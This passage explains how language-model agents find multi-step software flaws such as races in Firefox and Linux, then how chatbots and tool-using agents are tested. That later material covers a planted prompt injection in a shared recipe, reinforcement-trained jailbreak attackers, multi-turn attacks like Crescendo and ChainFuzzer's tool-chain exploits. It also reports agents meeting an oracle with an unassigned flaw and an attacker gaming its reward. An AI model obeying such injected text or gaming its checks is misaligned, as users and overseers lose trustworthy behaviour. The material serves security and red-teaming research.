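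KataGo's developers continued training to fix particular blind spots through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* announces that KataGo has also released stronger networks based on transformers. The 2024 result doesn't show whether these networks have the same weakness, because Tseng and colleagues trained their own, weaker transformer. To find out, a tester would have to train a new adversary against the new networks rather than only test them against the old ones.

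## Language-model agents that read code and test their guesses

Fuzzers, automata learners and random schedulers get most of their information about a program by running it. A language-model agent can also read the source code, work out what the programmer intended, and guess which series of actions or order of events would break the program. It can then write and run a test of that guess. Models often guess wrong, so testing the guess is as important as reading the code.

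### The working loop

Researchers at Anthropic used a simple version of this method to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company first released to a limited group of partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the steps:

1. The model scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants scores 1, while one that reads data from the internet or checks logins might score 5.
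2. Starting with the highest scores, a separate agent takes each file, reads it and forms a hypothesis about a flaw.
3. The agent writes a test and runs it on a working copy of the program in an isolated container. For memory errors, AddressSanitizer shows whether the test succeeded.
4. If nothing goes wrong, the agent can add debugging code to find out why, then change the test or drop the hypothesis.
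5. A new agent receives the finished bug report and checks that the flaw is real and important.

Such an agent would easily find the toy server's flaw. It could read RELEASE, notice that nothing empties `slot`, predict that USE will then write to freed memory, and send REQUEST, RELEASE, USE. The sanitizer would confirm the prediction on the first run. A coverage-guided fuzzer would discard the trace REQUEST, RELEASE, but the agent has a reason to build on it because it produces the state the prediction requires.

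An agent can also learn from failed tests. With the earlier flaw that needs five messages in order, it can print the server's variables after each message, see that the third one didn't have the expected effect, and correct only that message. But if its hypothesis is wrong, the agent can use up its whole budget testing for a flaw that doesn't exist.

A single agent can't cover a large program, according to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), because it follows one hypothesis at a time and fills its context window after reading a small part of the code. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, therefore splits the work into many separate investigations. Other agents then try to disprove each finding. Cloudflare recommends using a different model for this check because the same model tends to read the code the same way twice.

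### A stale flag in Firefox

REINS, which Zhang and colleagues used to find the Firefox bug mentioned earlier, applies the loop to thread order. A run may contain thousands of points where the scheduler could switch threads, too many for an agent to decide each one. So the agent names only the few events that matter, and a controlled scheduler arranges their order.

The bug is in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, which also runs WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. If WebAssembly code accesses an address outside its memory, the engine should turn this into an error that JavaScript can handle. A lock protects SpiderMonkey's collection of loaded WebAssembly code blocks. A separate flag, `CodeExists`, records whether the collection contains anything, and the engine checks for out-of-range accesses only if the flag is true. When a thread removes a block, it counts the remaining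 blocks while holding the lock, but updates the flag after releasing the lock.

| Step | What happens | Blocks | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main thread removes the last block and notes that none remain | 0 | true |
| 2 | A worker thread adds a block and sets the flag to true | 1 | true |
| 3 | The worker makes an out-of-range access, and the engine catches it | 1 | true |
| 4 | The main thread, using its old count, sets the flag to false | 1 | false |
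| 5 | The worker makes another out-of-range access; the engine skips the check and crashes | 1 | false |

As in the double withdrawal, one thread acts on an outdated value. A data-race detector would report nothing, because threads always hold the lock when they access the collection and use atomic operations on the flag.

REINS first runs the program several times without controlling it and records which threads access each shared variable and which locks they hold. Here, the record shows two threads writing to `CodeExists` without a lock. The agent then reads the surrounding code and works out that the flag should always match the collection. It hypothesizes that one thread can add a block after another thread has done its count but before that other thread updates the flag.

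A second agent turns the hypothesis into a plan for the scheduler. The plan can contain ordering constraints, such as "this write must come before that one", and state constraints, such as "the flag must be true when this write happens". Models sometimes refer to variables or lines of code that don't exist, so REINS checks every reference in the plan. During a run, the scheduler holds back threads that would act too early and chooses at random among threads that the plan doesn't mention. If only held threads remain, it releases one to keep the program from hanging.

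The first plan for SpiderMonkey required only that the worker set the flag to true before the main thread set it to false. Every run satisfied this, and none crashed. The agent worked out that this was because the main thread was writing before the worker had started running its WebAssembly code, and the worker then added another block, which set the flag back to true. The second plan required the worker to update the flag before steps 3, 4 and 5 happened in order, with the flag true just before step 4. This triggered the crash, and REINS saved the scheduler's decisions so that developers could replay the crash.

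REINS also records how many ordering constraints each run satisfied before it got stuck. This count measures progress towards a particular bug, which neither code coverage nor PCT can do. If a run gets stuck, the agent changes the constraint that blocked it. If a run satisfies the whole plan without failing, as in the first attempt here, the agent looks for a missing constraint or drops the hypothesis.

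### Fewer runs, but more time

Zhang and colleagues ran REINS with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave every tool five hours per program. The tools nearly tied on 52 mostly small programs with one known bug each. REINS found 48 bugs, RFF 47 and SURW 46. All the tools missed the same four, and RFF missed one more because it didn't support the program.

REINS found each bug within about 100 controlled runs, whereas the other tools needed thousands on the hardest programs. But it took about 7 minutes to find a typical bug, 100 to 1,000 times as long as the others, because the agent has to read and reason. For programs this small, a random scheduler is the better choice.

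The second comparison used the 1,500 artificial bugs on which Zhao and colleagues had tested SURW:

| Tool | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| REINS | 769 |
| SURW | 731 |
| RFF | 645 |
| PCT, depth 10 | 489 |
| Random walk | 439 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 413 |

REINS's lead over SURW is small, and each tool ran only once. REINS found more bugs in seven of the 15 underlying programs, SURW found more in seven, and they tied on one. The time limit also affects the ranking. SURW did better when Zhao and colleagues let it run up to 10,000 schedules per target, far more than it could complete in five hours on some of the slower programs. REINS, SURW and RFF were still finding bugs when time ran out. Each program had only one test input, so no tool could find bugs that need a different input.

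REINS did worst on three programs. It found 36 bugs in `raytrace` to SURW's 60, 19 in `blackscholes` to SURW's 32, and 66 in `ferret` to RFF's 80. The bugs it missed there appear only when a variable reaches a particular value, which takes many switches between threads, some in the middle of a single statement. The agent understood the conditions correctly, but REINS can't switch threads at some of these points and tries relatively few interleavings. SURW and RFF work on the compiled program, so they can switch inside a statement, and they run so many interleavings that the value sometimes appears.

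REINS used between 5.7 million and 153 million input tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads) per target. The model service had already stored about 90% of these, and it charges much less for stored tokens. Running the agents in parallel would save time, but the team ran them one after another to keep the comparison fair and stay within usage limits.

The team also removed parts of REINS to measure what each contributes. They used five versions of `x264`, a video encoder, with 100 planted bugs in total. An investigation here means one agent testing one hypothesis.

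| Version | Bugs found | Investigations that triggered a bug | Input tokens per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REINS | 68 | 17.6% | 62.5 million |
| Hypotheses formed without reading the code | 56 | 11.8% | 118.4 million |
| General agent with only the scheduler | 46 | – | 72.2 million |
| Hypotheses formed without recorded memory accesses | 41 | 6.6% | 79.4 million |
| Random walk | 30 | – | – |

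The recorded accesses made the largest difference. Without them, the agent proposed many bugs in code that the given input never runs, and the scheduler waited for events that couldn't happen. When the agent didn't read the code first, it proposed many benign races, and ruling them out nearly doubled the number of tokens used. `x264` was one of the programs on which REINS did best, so these differences may be smaller on other programs.

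Revising the plans also helped, since the first plan for a hypothesis triggered 45 of the 68 bugs and revised plans triggered the other 23. REINS found all 30 bugs that the random walk found, so a tester could run the random walk first and then use the agent to look for the rest.

REINS also found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects. Developers have confirmed and fixed the three in SpiderMonkey, which has about 1.2 million lines of code. This is better evidence that an agent can handle large programs than the benchmark results are. But REINS detects only bugs that cause crashes, failed checks or hangs.

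### Races in the Linux kernel

A language model can sometimes find a timing-dependent bug without working as an agent. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 to find a race condition in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand and used the bugs already found there as a quick benchmark for o3. The model had no tools, so it could only read the code and report what looked wrong.

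o3 found a known benchmark bug in only a small share of its attempts. A low hit rate is manageable if attempts are cheap, but without a way to run tests, a person has to check all the wrong answers.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent and a fuzzer worked together. The Arizona State University team found a race condition (CVE-2026-31419) in Linux's bonding driver, which makes several network cards work as one.

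In one mode, the driver sends every packet through all the cards. It makes a copy for each card except the last, which gets the original, and the kernel then frees the original. The driver used to identify the last card by checking a list that another thread could change. A second thread could add card C just after the driver had sent the original through card B, the last on the list. The driver would then move on to C, treat C as the last card, and use the original again after the kernel had freed it. A one-line fix identifies the last card from a count taken before sending starts.

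The flaw remained from January 2022 to March 2026, although Syzkaller was fuzzing the kernel throughout. It can occur only when one thread sends a packet while another changes the driver's settings. A fuzzer can reach both pieces of code separately, but once neither produces new coverage, it is unlikely to keep running them, especially at the same time.

The agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, identified the related functions from the source code and directed Syzkaller to concentrate on them. The fuzzer eventually triggered the crash. The crash report showed a use-after-free but not its cause, and the agent had no reliable way to reproduce it. The agent proposed that the race caused the crash and wrote tests to check. Many of the tests failed, but the agent confirmed the cause within several hours without human help.

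Combining an agent with a fuzzer makes sense for finding race conditions. The agent can read the code to identify two operations that might conflict, but hitting the harmful timing may still take many attempts, and a fuzzer can make those attempts with far less computation than an agent.

### Old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Some multi-step vulnerabilities require a combination of conditions that looks impossible or that ordinary inputs never produce, but no unusual timing. Carlini and colleagues describe two that Mythos Preview found without human help after the first prompt.

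The first flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the gaps in what the receiver has confirmed. A missing check allowed a confirmation to start far outside the valid range, which was usually harmless. Elsewhere, the code could delete the only gap on the list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which would crash the system. This could happen only if the same number was both below one limit and above another, which was possible because the comparisons wrapped around for very distant numbers, and the missing check let such a number through. Finding the flaw meant connecting the missing check, the deleted gap and the wraparound.

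The other flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which slice each block of pixels belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice", but nothing stopped a frame from having a slice with that number. In such a frame, FFmpeg could treat an empty position as a real neighbour and write outside its memory. Normal videos use only a handful of slices per frame. Fuzzers missed the flaw for 16 years, probably in part because each additional slice runs the same code and so adds no code coverage.

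The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but the total cost is a fairer measure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

Results also depend on the model. In a separate test, Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, more than twice as many as either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6. The REINS and bonding-driver results came from those two weaker models, so the same methods could probably find more now.

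### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, reports a much larger search with an unreleased model. It looked for privilege-escalation flaws, which let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives the results of each stage:

| Stage | Result |
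|---|---|
| Select security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach | About 7% of the kernel |
| Read it for possible flaws | 2,308 candidates in 12 hours |
| Reproduce the candidates in isolated virtual machines | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Show that an ordinary user could gain full control | 1,169 successful demonstrations |
| Group demonstrations that use the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

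The October run cost $1,213,430 in model fees, or about $1,280 per flaw. This includes fees for failed candidates but not the time of the security researchers who review every finding before OpenAI reports it. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a July run with the GPT-5.6 Sol model found 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber found 24 in June. The October run cost more than twice as much as the July run, so a better model isn't the only reason it found more flaws.

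The agents failed to reproduce 584 of the candidates, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis by the model accounted for only 3% of them. Some of the rest may need hardware that the virtual machines lacked, as many of the bugs in the study by Gong, Lin and colleagues did.

Even a successful demonstration can be misleading. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 had used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. The oracle had checked only whether the agent gained full control, not which flaw it used. All 20 exposed a real flaw, but they didn't confirm the hypothesis under test. A developer who fixed only the assigned flaw would have left the other one open. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added a separate check that each demonstration uses the assigned flaw.

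Help Net Security doesn't report how many of the 948 flaws were races, so its totals don't measure how well the method finds timing-dependent vulnerabilities. Kernel developers already knew about some of the flaws. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, 61 had a fix in the main version of Linux, and people were publicly discussing 299 others.

### Harnesses written by models

Models also make other testing methods easier to use by writing harnesses. Bajaj and colleagues found a flaw in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, that shows why this matters. When a program receives several network messages at once, XNU can reuse an existing buffer if it is large enough. A reversed check made XNU reuse buffers that were too small. The mistake is easy to see in the code, and a comment just above it describes the correct behaviour. But fuzzing would find it only with a harness that varies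 both the buffer sizes and the size and number of incoming messages. The flaw remained in released versions of macOS from September 2023 to March 2026.

Another XNU flaw, a use after free in a complex network protocol, went unnoticed for more than ten years. To trigger it, the tester has to control the other endpoint, and existing protocol software is not flexible enough to send the necessary messages. The agent wrote its own implementation and used it to reproduce the flaw. De Ruiter and Poll described similar work, building a translator for TLS, as the main effort in automata learning. Agents could therefore make that method less laborious too.

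OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a fuzzing lab in less than a day, which would take several weeks by hand. This is OpenAI's account of its own model, not a controlled comparison. Trail of Bits also built a system that extracts the underlying mistake from each past vulnerability and searches other projects for it. Judging agents remove duplicates and likely false alarms, and engineers check the findings that have the strongest evidence.

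Someone still has to compare a model-written harness with how the program actually runs, because the harness may call functions in an order the program never uses.

### False alarms

Reports are most reliable when a sanitizer can check them. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and Carlini and colleagues say all were real. Anthropic's scanning service also sent 372 reports, each with a test and a sanitizer log, to the maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing compiled software. The maintainer, pancake (2026), reports spotting no false positives in *Myths in R2Land*.

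The results are worse when the agent has to judge what the program should do. Bajaj and colleagues received more than 200 reports on about 25 web applications. Agents had run a test for each report, and other agents had cut the list in half, but the researchers still found many false alarms. One agent reported that a user could access another user's data, when the application's rules allowed both users to see it. The agent had misunderstood the rule, so running the test again would not have exposed the mistake.

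Bajaj and colleagues also looked for flaws in Windows drivers without running them, and most of their agents' hypotheses were wrong. They filtered the hypotheses with symbolic execution, which checks mathematically whether any input can cause the suspected failure. In another project, an agent reported that a Bluetooth device used blank encryption keys. It withdrew the report after recorded network traffic showed that the device didn't use that part of the code.

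For flaws that never cause a crash, agents can help write the oracle. For example, an agent could read the bank's code and propose the rule for how the money must add up. A person who understands the business should confirm the rule, because an agent that misreads the code will write a wrong check. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find flaws that break a program's own rules, and the simplest methods worked best.

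### Memorised bugs

A model may have read about a published bug during training, so finding it again is weak evidence that the model can find new ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore focused on unknown flaws. In their larger benchmark, Zhang and colleagues renamed variables and removed markers that could have revealed the planted bugs. They also point out that a general agent with the same model found far fewer bugs than REINS, which suggests that memory alone doesn't explain the result. A model that remembers where a bug is still has to produce an interleaving that triggers it.

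Knowledge of old bugs is still useful in practice. Bajaj and colleagues used agents to rewrite 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. They then gave other agents details of flaws in the original libraries. In a single pass, these agents found an average of several recurring flaws per library, even though the agents that wrote the new code had been told to avoid them.

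### More reports than developers can handle

Finding a flaw now takes less time than fixing it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) covers 1,596 verified vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in open-source projects over about nine weeks. Outside security firms confirmed 90.8% of those they checked. The model produced about 25 verified findings a day, while developers published about 1.5 fixes a day. About 6% of the reported flaws had a public fix, though some developers may have fixed others without announcing it.

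False and unimportant vulnerability reports take up reviewers' time. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* states that the software company received over 1,390 reports from outside researchers in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical report. Elastic built an AI system that does a first assessment for about $2 and can try to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. Because the system agreed with human decisions on only 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes, a person still makes the final decision.

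Races are harder to report to developers than ordinary crashes, because the same test may run without failing every time they try it. A saved interleaving like those from REINS removes this problem, and a test that triggers the race only occasionally should at least come with a note of how often it does so. Even accurate reports take time to handle. radare2's security policy calls for disclosing and fixing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, and pancake, who maintains radare2 alone as a hobby, received all 372 reports in one email.

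## Testing chatbots and tool-using agents over many steps

The agents in the previous section tested ordinary programs, but agents and chatbots need testing too. A conversation is a trace in which the system under test writes half the messages. A chatbot reads the whole conversation before each reply, so its earlier replies can affect its later ones. If the refund bot described earlier tells a customer on turn two that exceptions are possible, that sentence is part of its input when the customer asks for one on turn six.

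A fixed list of customer messages therefore doesn't determine the trace. If each reply can go in only three meaningfully different directions, a script of five messages can lead to 3^5, or 243, conversations. To make a failure reproducible, a tester has to save the replies as well as the messages, and run the script enough times to estimate how often it fails.

An agent's trace also contains its tool calls and whatever the tools return. An email that the agent opens on step 3 can still affect what it does on step 30.

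### Instructions hidden in data

An agent receives its user's instructions and the data it reads as the same kind of text, and it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection, the data contains instructions, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages among the places where an agent may encounter such instructions.

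For example, suppose a user asks an agent to copy a soup's ingredients from a shared recipe to a shopping list. The agent has one tool that reads documents and another that adds items to the list. The tester has put a note in the recipe that asks any AI system reading it to add a pineapple. If a pineapple appears on the list, the test has exposed a failure.

Both tools work correctly. The first should return the whole document, including the note, and the second should accept a pineapple if the user wants one. Testing either tool alone misses the failure, which occurs only when text from the first reaches the second. The oracle is simple here, but the tester should also run the task without the note, in case the agent adds unexpected items anyway.

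### Training an attacker against a defender

Testers can also train a language model to find such failures. Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, in which a message or conversation gets a model to produce something it should refuse. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a method developed at Microsoft that works as follows:

1. The attacker model receives a goal, which is something the defender model should refuse to provide, and writes a message.
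2. The defender replies.
3. A third model, the judge, scores the reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it achieves the goal.
4. The attacker reads the reply and writes its next message. The conversation ends when a score passes 0.9 or the turns run out.

An earlier method, SEMA, has the attacker write all its messages before the conversation starts, so it can't react to what the defender says.

The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, which raises the problem of credit assignment: if a five-message conversation succeeds, it isn't obvious which messages helped. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat every turn as a separate training example with its own score. A message that gets a refusal scores close to zero, even if the conversation succeeds later.

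Scoring each turn gives the attacker quick feedback but undervalues preparation. In the toy server, RELEASE earned no reward, but Q-learning still gave it some value because it led to a state where USE would earn one. Turn-by-turn scores don't pass later rewards back to earlier steps. The judge partly makes up for this with a second score, which rates whether the attacker's messages, as a series, progress towards the goal.

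The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each score with others for the same goal:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)
```

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose four messages in a group score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the advantages are about −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 and 1.68. Training makes the fourth message more likely and the others less likely. If all four score 0, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing, the same difficulty as with the five-message flaw.

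The group contains every turn from several attempts at one goal. An opening message is therefore compared with messages that achieve the goal, and can get a negative advantage even if it was a sensible way to start.

The attacker often avoided the task by answering the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to answer it, so the team sets the second score to zero when the attacker's message looks like an answer.

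### What the training achieved

The largest of three attacker models, with 14 billion parameters, tried to get GPT-4.1 to comply with the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It succeeded on 79.5% of them with one message and 91% with up to five turns. The same model with the same instructions but no training as an attacker reached 60% in five turns. The trained attacker also succeeded on at least 82% of requests against three models it hadn't trained against.

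Removing a model's safety training doesn't make it a good attacker. The best "uncensored" model the team tried reached 55%.

In a second experiment, the defender, a model with 7 billion parameters, learned too. The two models took turns training, each frozen while the other learned. The defender earned rewards for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests helpfully, because without the second reward it could have scored well by refusing everything. The table shows the results, along with those of AdvGame, an earlier method.

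| Test | Before training | Trained against 7B attacker | Trained against 14B attacker | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| Attacks that succeed, DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 10.3% |
| Attacks that succeed, WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% | 94.4% |
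| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 81.2% |

The stronger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 0.8%. These requests are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Scores on general knowledge barely changed.

These defenders did improve, but they trained only against single messages, so their gains are not evidence that they better resist attacks that build up over several turns.

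Starting with a trained attacker also helped. If both models start from scratch, the defender quickly wins every exchange, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The team that trained an opponent for KataGo had a similar problem and solved it by starting the opponent against weak versions of the program.

The attacker's biggest weakness as a testing tool is its lack of variety. During training it settled on a narrow set of approaches, and two published remedies didn't fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this narrowness explains why the defender did badly on DAN, whose attacks look different from those it trained on. A tester who wants a list of different weaknesses would have to run several attackers or explicitly reward new strategies.

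The judge limits which failures an attacker can look for. Most judges recognise offensive or dangerous text but may miss failures such as leaked data or unsafe code. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a large model write a separate scoring guide for each goal. They used these guides to train a small attacker at NVIDIA, which also improved on goals absent from its training. They checked those results with separate, purpose-built detectors, which makes it less likely that the attacker had merely learned to score well with the judge. Their attacker sends only one message per attack.

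### Several steps or several tries?

A five-turn attacker beats a one-turn attacker in most published comparisons, but it also gets up to five chances. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies. Yet five independent one-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.65^5) of succeeding at least once.

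That figure assumes that every request is equally hard, so it isn't a proper control either. If some requests fail every time, five tries will succeed on fewer requests than the figure implies. In the extreme case, where 35% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, repeating them adds nothing. Measuring the effect of repetition requires sending each single message five times.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that if an N-turn attack counts as a success whenever any turn succeeds, it should be compared with a single-turn attacker given N attempts. If the multi-turn attacker succeeds less often, repeating single-turn attacks works better. *SEMA-Auto* counts only the last turn, which makes attacks of different lengths comparable but ignores chatbot failures on earlier turns, which a developer fixing the chatbot would still want to know about.

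Counting a success on any turn also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies, it will report a false success in about 10% of five-turn conversations. *SEMA-Auto* reran the judge from one published attack on replies that judge had already accepted, and it accepted 92% of them again.

Some multi-turn attacks hardly use their later turns. *PsychJail* (2026) rewards its attacker more for succeeding early, and the median success came on the first turn. Most of each five-turn conversation therefore shows what happened after the failure and gives little evidence of its cause.

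Extra turns added little to the attacker's success in *David vs. Goliath* (2026). The attacker, trained against a tool-using agent, reached a peak success rate of 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with one longer turn. Both versions ended up writing short messages of about 70 tokens.

### What equal conditions change

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five published multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests in *MT-JailBench*. They first ran each attack with its original settings, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target, then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Separately, they required three judges to agree instead of using each attack's own judge. The table shows success rates against GPT-4o.

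| Attack | Original settings | Equal limits | Three judges | Equal limits and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Much of the apparent difference between attacks such as Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door came from larger budgets and lenient judges. Under equal limits, some success rates fell by as much as 36 percentage points across the four models tested. Crescendo moved from fourth place to first, and Foot-In-The-Door fell from third to last.

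Crescendo's stability suggests that its success doesn't depend on a huge number of tries. But all five attacks use several turns, so the experiment doesn't compare Crescendo with the same number of single messages. Zhang and colleagues also found that running one fixed strategy repeatedly, with some randomness, eventually did about as well as generating many different strategies.

A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attackers should give both the same judge and the same number of messages to the target, counting abandoned attempts. A multi-turn attacker benefits because it learns from refusals, and perhaps also because the earlier conversation affects the target's responses. The comparison should separate these effects, because only the second is a multi-step vulnerability.

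*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) compares a five-turn attacker with a single-turn attacker that can also send five messages and learn from each reply, but whose target receives every message as a new conversation. If the single-turn attacker does as well, the target's memory isn't the weakness. A simpler check for an individual failure is to send the last message alone in many fresh conversations. If it works as often as it did in the full conversation, the earlier turns were unnecessary, and the developer has a shorter trace to work from.

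Some evidence also suggests that extra turns help attacks succeed. *MultiBreak* (2026) counts only one attempt per conversation and finds that success rises with the number of turns. However, the single-message attacks in that comparison came from a different tool, which may explain some of the gap. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) limits every attack to 20 messages per run, including those the attacker takes back. Its own multi-turn attack still outperformed the others on some targets with a fifth of their budget.

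*APort Vault* (2026) may explain why the results disagree. It records attempts to make payment agents send money they shouldn't. Across seven types of attack, single-turn attempts succeeded 10 times and multi-turn attempts 130 times, with similar numbers of attempts. But one type, forged receipts, accounted for 112 of the 130. For the other six types combined, single-turn attempts succeeded 9 times and multi-turn attempts 18 times, in roughly 35,000 attempts each. The benefit of extra turns probably depends mostly on the type of attack, so an average over all types can mislead.

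### Following data from tool to tool

An agent with 50 tools has 50^4, or 6.25 million, possible sequences of four tool calls, and most of them make no sense. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this search by starting from the operations that could do damage and working backwards.

Their tool, ChainFuzzer, looks for data flows that start with something an outsider can influence and end in a sensitive operation, such as running a command, executing code or querying a database. Suppose a user asks an agent for a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they run a stranger's code. ChainFuzzer finds such chains in three stages.

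ChainFuzzer reads each tool's source code and marks the tools whose inputs can reach a sensitive operation. It then looks for earlier tools that could supply those inputs and links them into chains. The connection may be direct, as when a search tool returns an address that a download tool accepts, or indirect, as when one tool saves a file that another reads later. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would use.

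**Reaching the chains.** An agent chooses its own tools, so it may not follow a known chain of tool calls. ChainFuzzer writes a request that should lead to the chain, runs the agent and records each tool call with its arguments, result and any error. It compares this trace with the intended chain, finds where the agent departed from it and edits that part of the request. For example, the agent may have tried to read a file that no earlier step had created. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once it produces the whole chain five times in a row.

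To test the chains, ChainFuzzer places a test value either in the user's request or in outside data that the agent reads. If the model refuses to pass the value on, ChainFuzzer changes its form and tries again. An oracle for each type of operation then checks whether the value got through. The database oracle, for example, checks for an unexpected change in the results.

The first stage resembles Razzer, which searched kernel code for suspicious pairs before running anything. The second stage takes the place of a controlled scheduler. A tester cannot force an agent to call its tools in a given sequence, so ChainFuzzer has to find a request that makes the agent choose that sequence.

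### 365 vulnerabilities in 20 agents

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agent applications, which had 998 tools in total and used GPT-5.1 as their model. It extracted 2,388 chains, found reliable requests for 2,213 and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of the vulnerabilities, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool.

The search took 68 hours and used 120.8 million tokens, about 331,000 per vulnerability. It found the first vulnerability in each application after 19 minutes on average.

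The team also removed each stage in turn:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full ChainFuzzer | 365 |
| Without chain extraction | 63 |
| Without repairs to the request | 96 |
| Without mutation of the test value | 132 |

The first ablation is less informative than it seems, because the full results contain exactly 63 single-tool vulnerabilities, and a version that can't follow data between tools could hardly find any others. The second is more informative, because it shows that most chains can't be triggered until the request is repaired. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the chain in 27% of runs with the initial request and in 95% with the repaired one.

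Mutation raised the share of successful tests from 18% to 89% in another experiment. But the researchers sampled from vulnerabilities the full tool had already confirmed, which favours mutation.

In 225 of the 365 cases, the test value came from the user. This is a serious problem if a stranger can use an agent on a company's server, but much less so if people run the agent on their own computers. For commands, the oracle checked only that the test value reached the sensitive operation, not that it had a harmful effect. Wu and colleagues compare ChainFuzzer only with reduced versions of itself, so its advantage over other tools is unknown.

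The method needs the tools' source code and a list of sensitive operations. It would miss the pineapple on the shopping list, because adding an item isn't one of those operations. It would also miss an agent that emails the wrong customer. Detecting these failures requires an oracle based on what the user asked for.

### Go-Explore and its archive

ChainFuzzer begins with a chain it wants to reach. Go-Explore, a reinforcement learning method originally developed for games, explores without such a target. It keeps an archive of states it has reached, then repeats these steps:

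1. Pick a state from the archive, preferring those it has rarely visited.
2. Restore the system to that state.
3. Try several new actions from there.
4. Add any new state to the archive.

This avoids rediscovering a long opening every time, much as Nyx-Net's snapshots do for a server. It also rewards progress before any failure occurs.

Someone has to define what counts as a new state for an agent. If two runs count as the same whenever the agent used the same tools, all refusals look alike, because the agent used no tools in any of them. Adding the user's recent messages to the definition separates these cases but can fill the archive with runs that differ only trivially. AFLNet and the Q-learning scheduler had the same difficulty labeling states.

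Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used Go-Explore to look for prompt injections in an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, in 28 runs of 20 to 180 seconds. The agent could use files, email, the web and a command line, all in a simulated environment. Ten of the runs compared two definitions of a state with five random seeds each:

| Random seed | Tool names only | Tools, arguments, results and messages |
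|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
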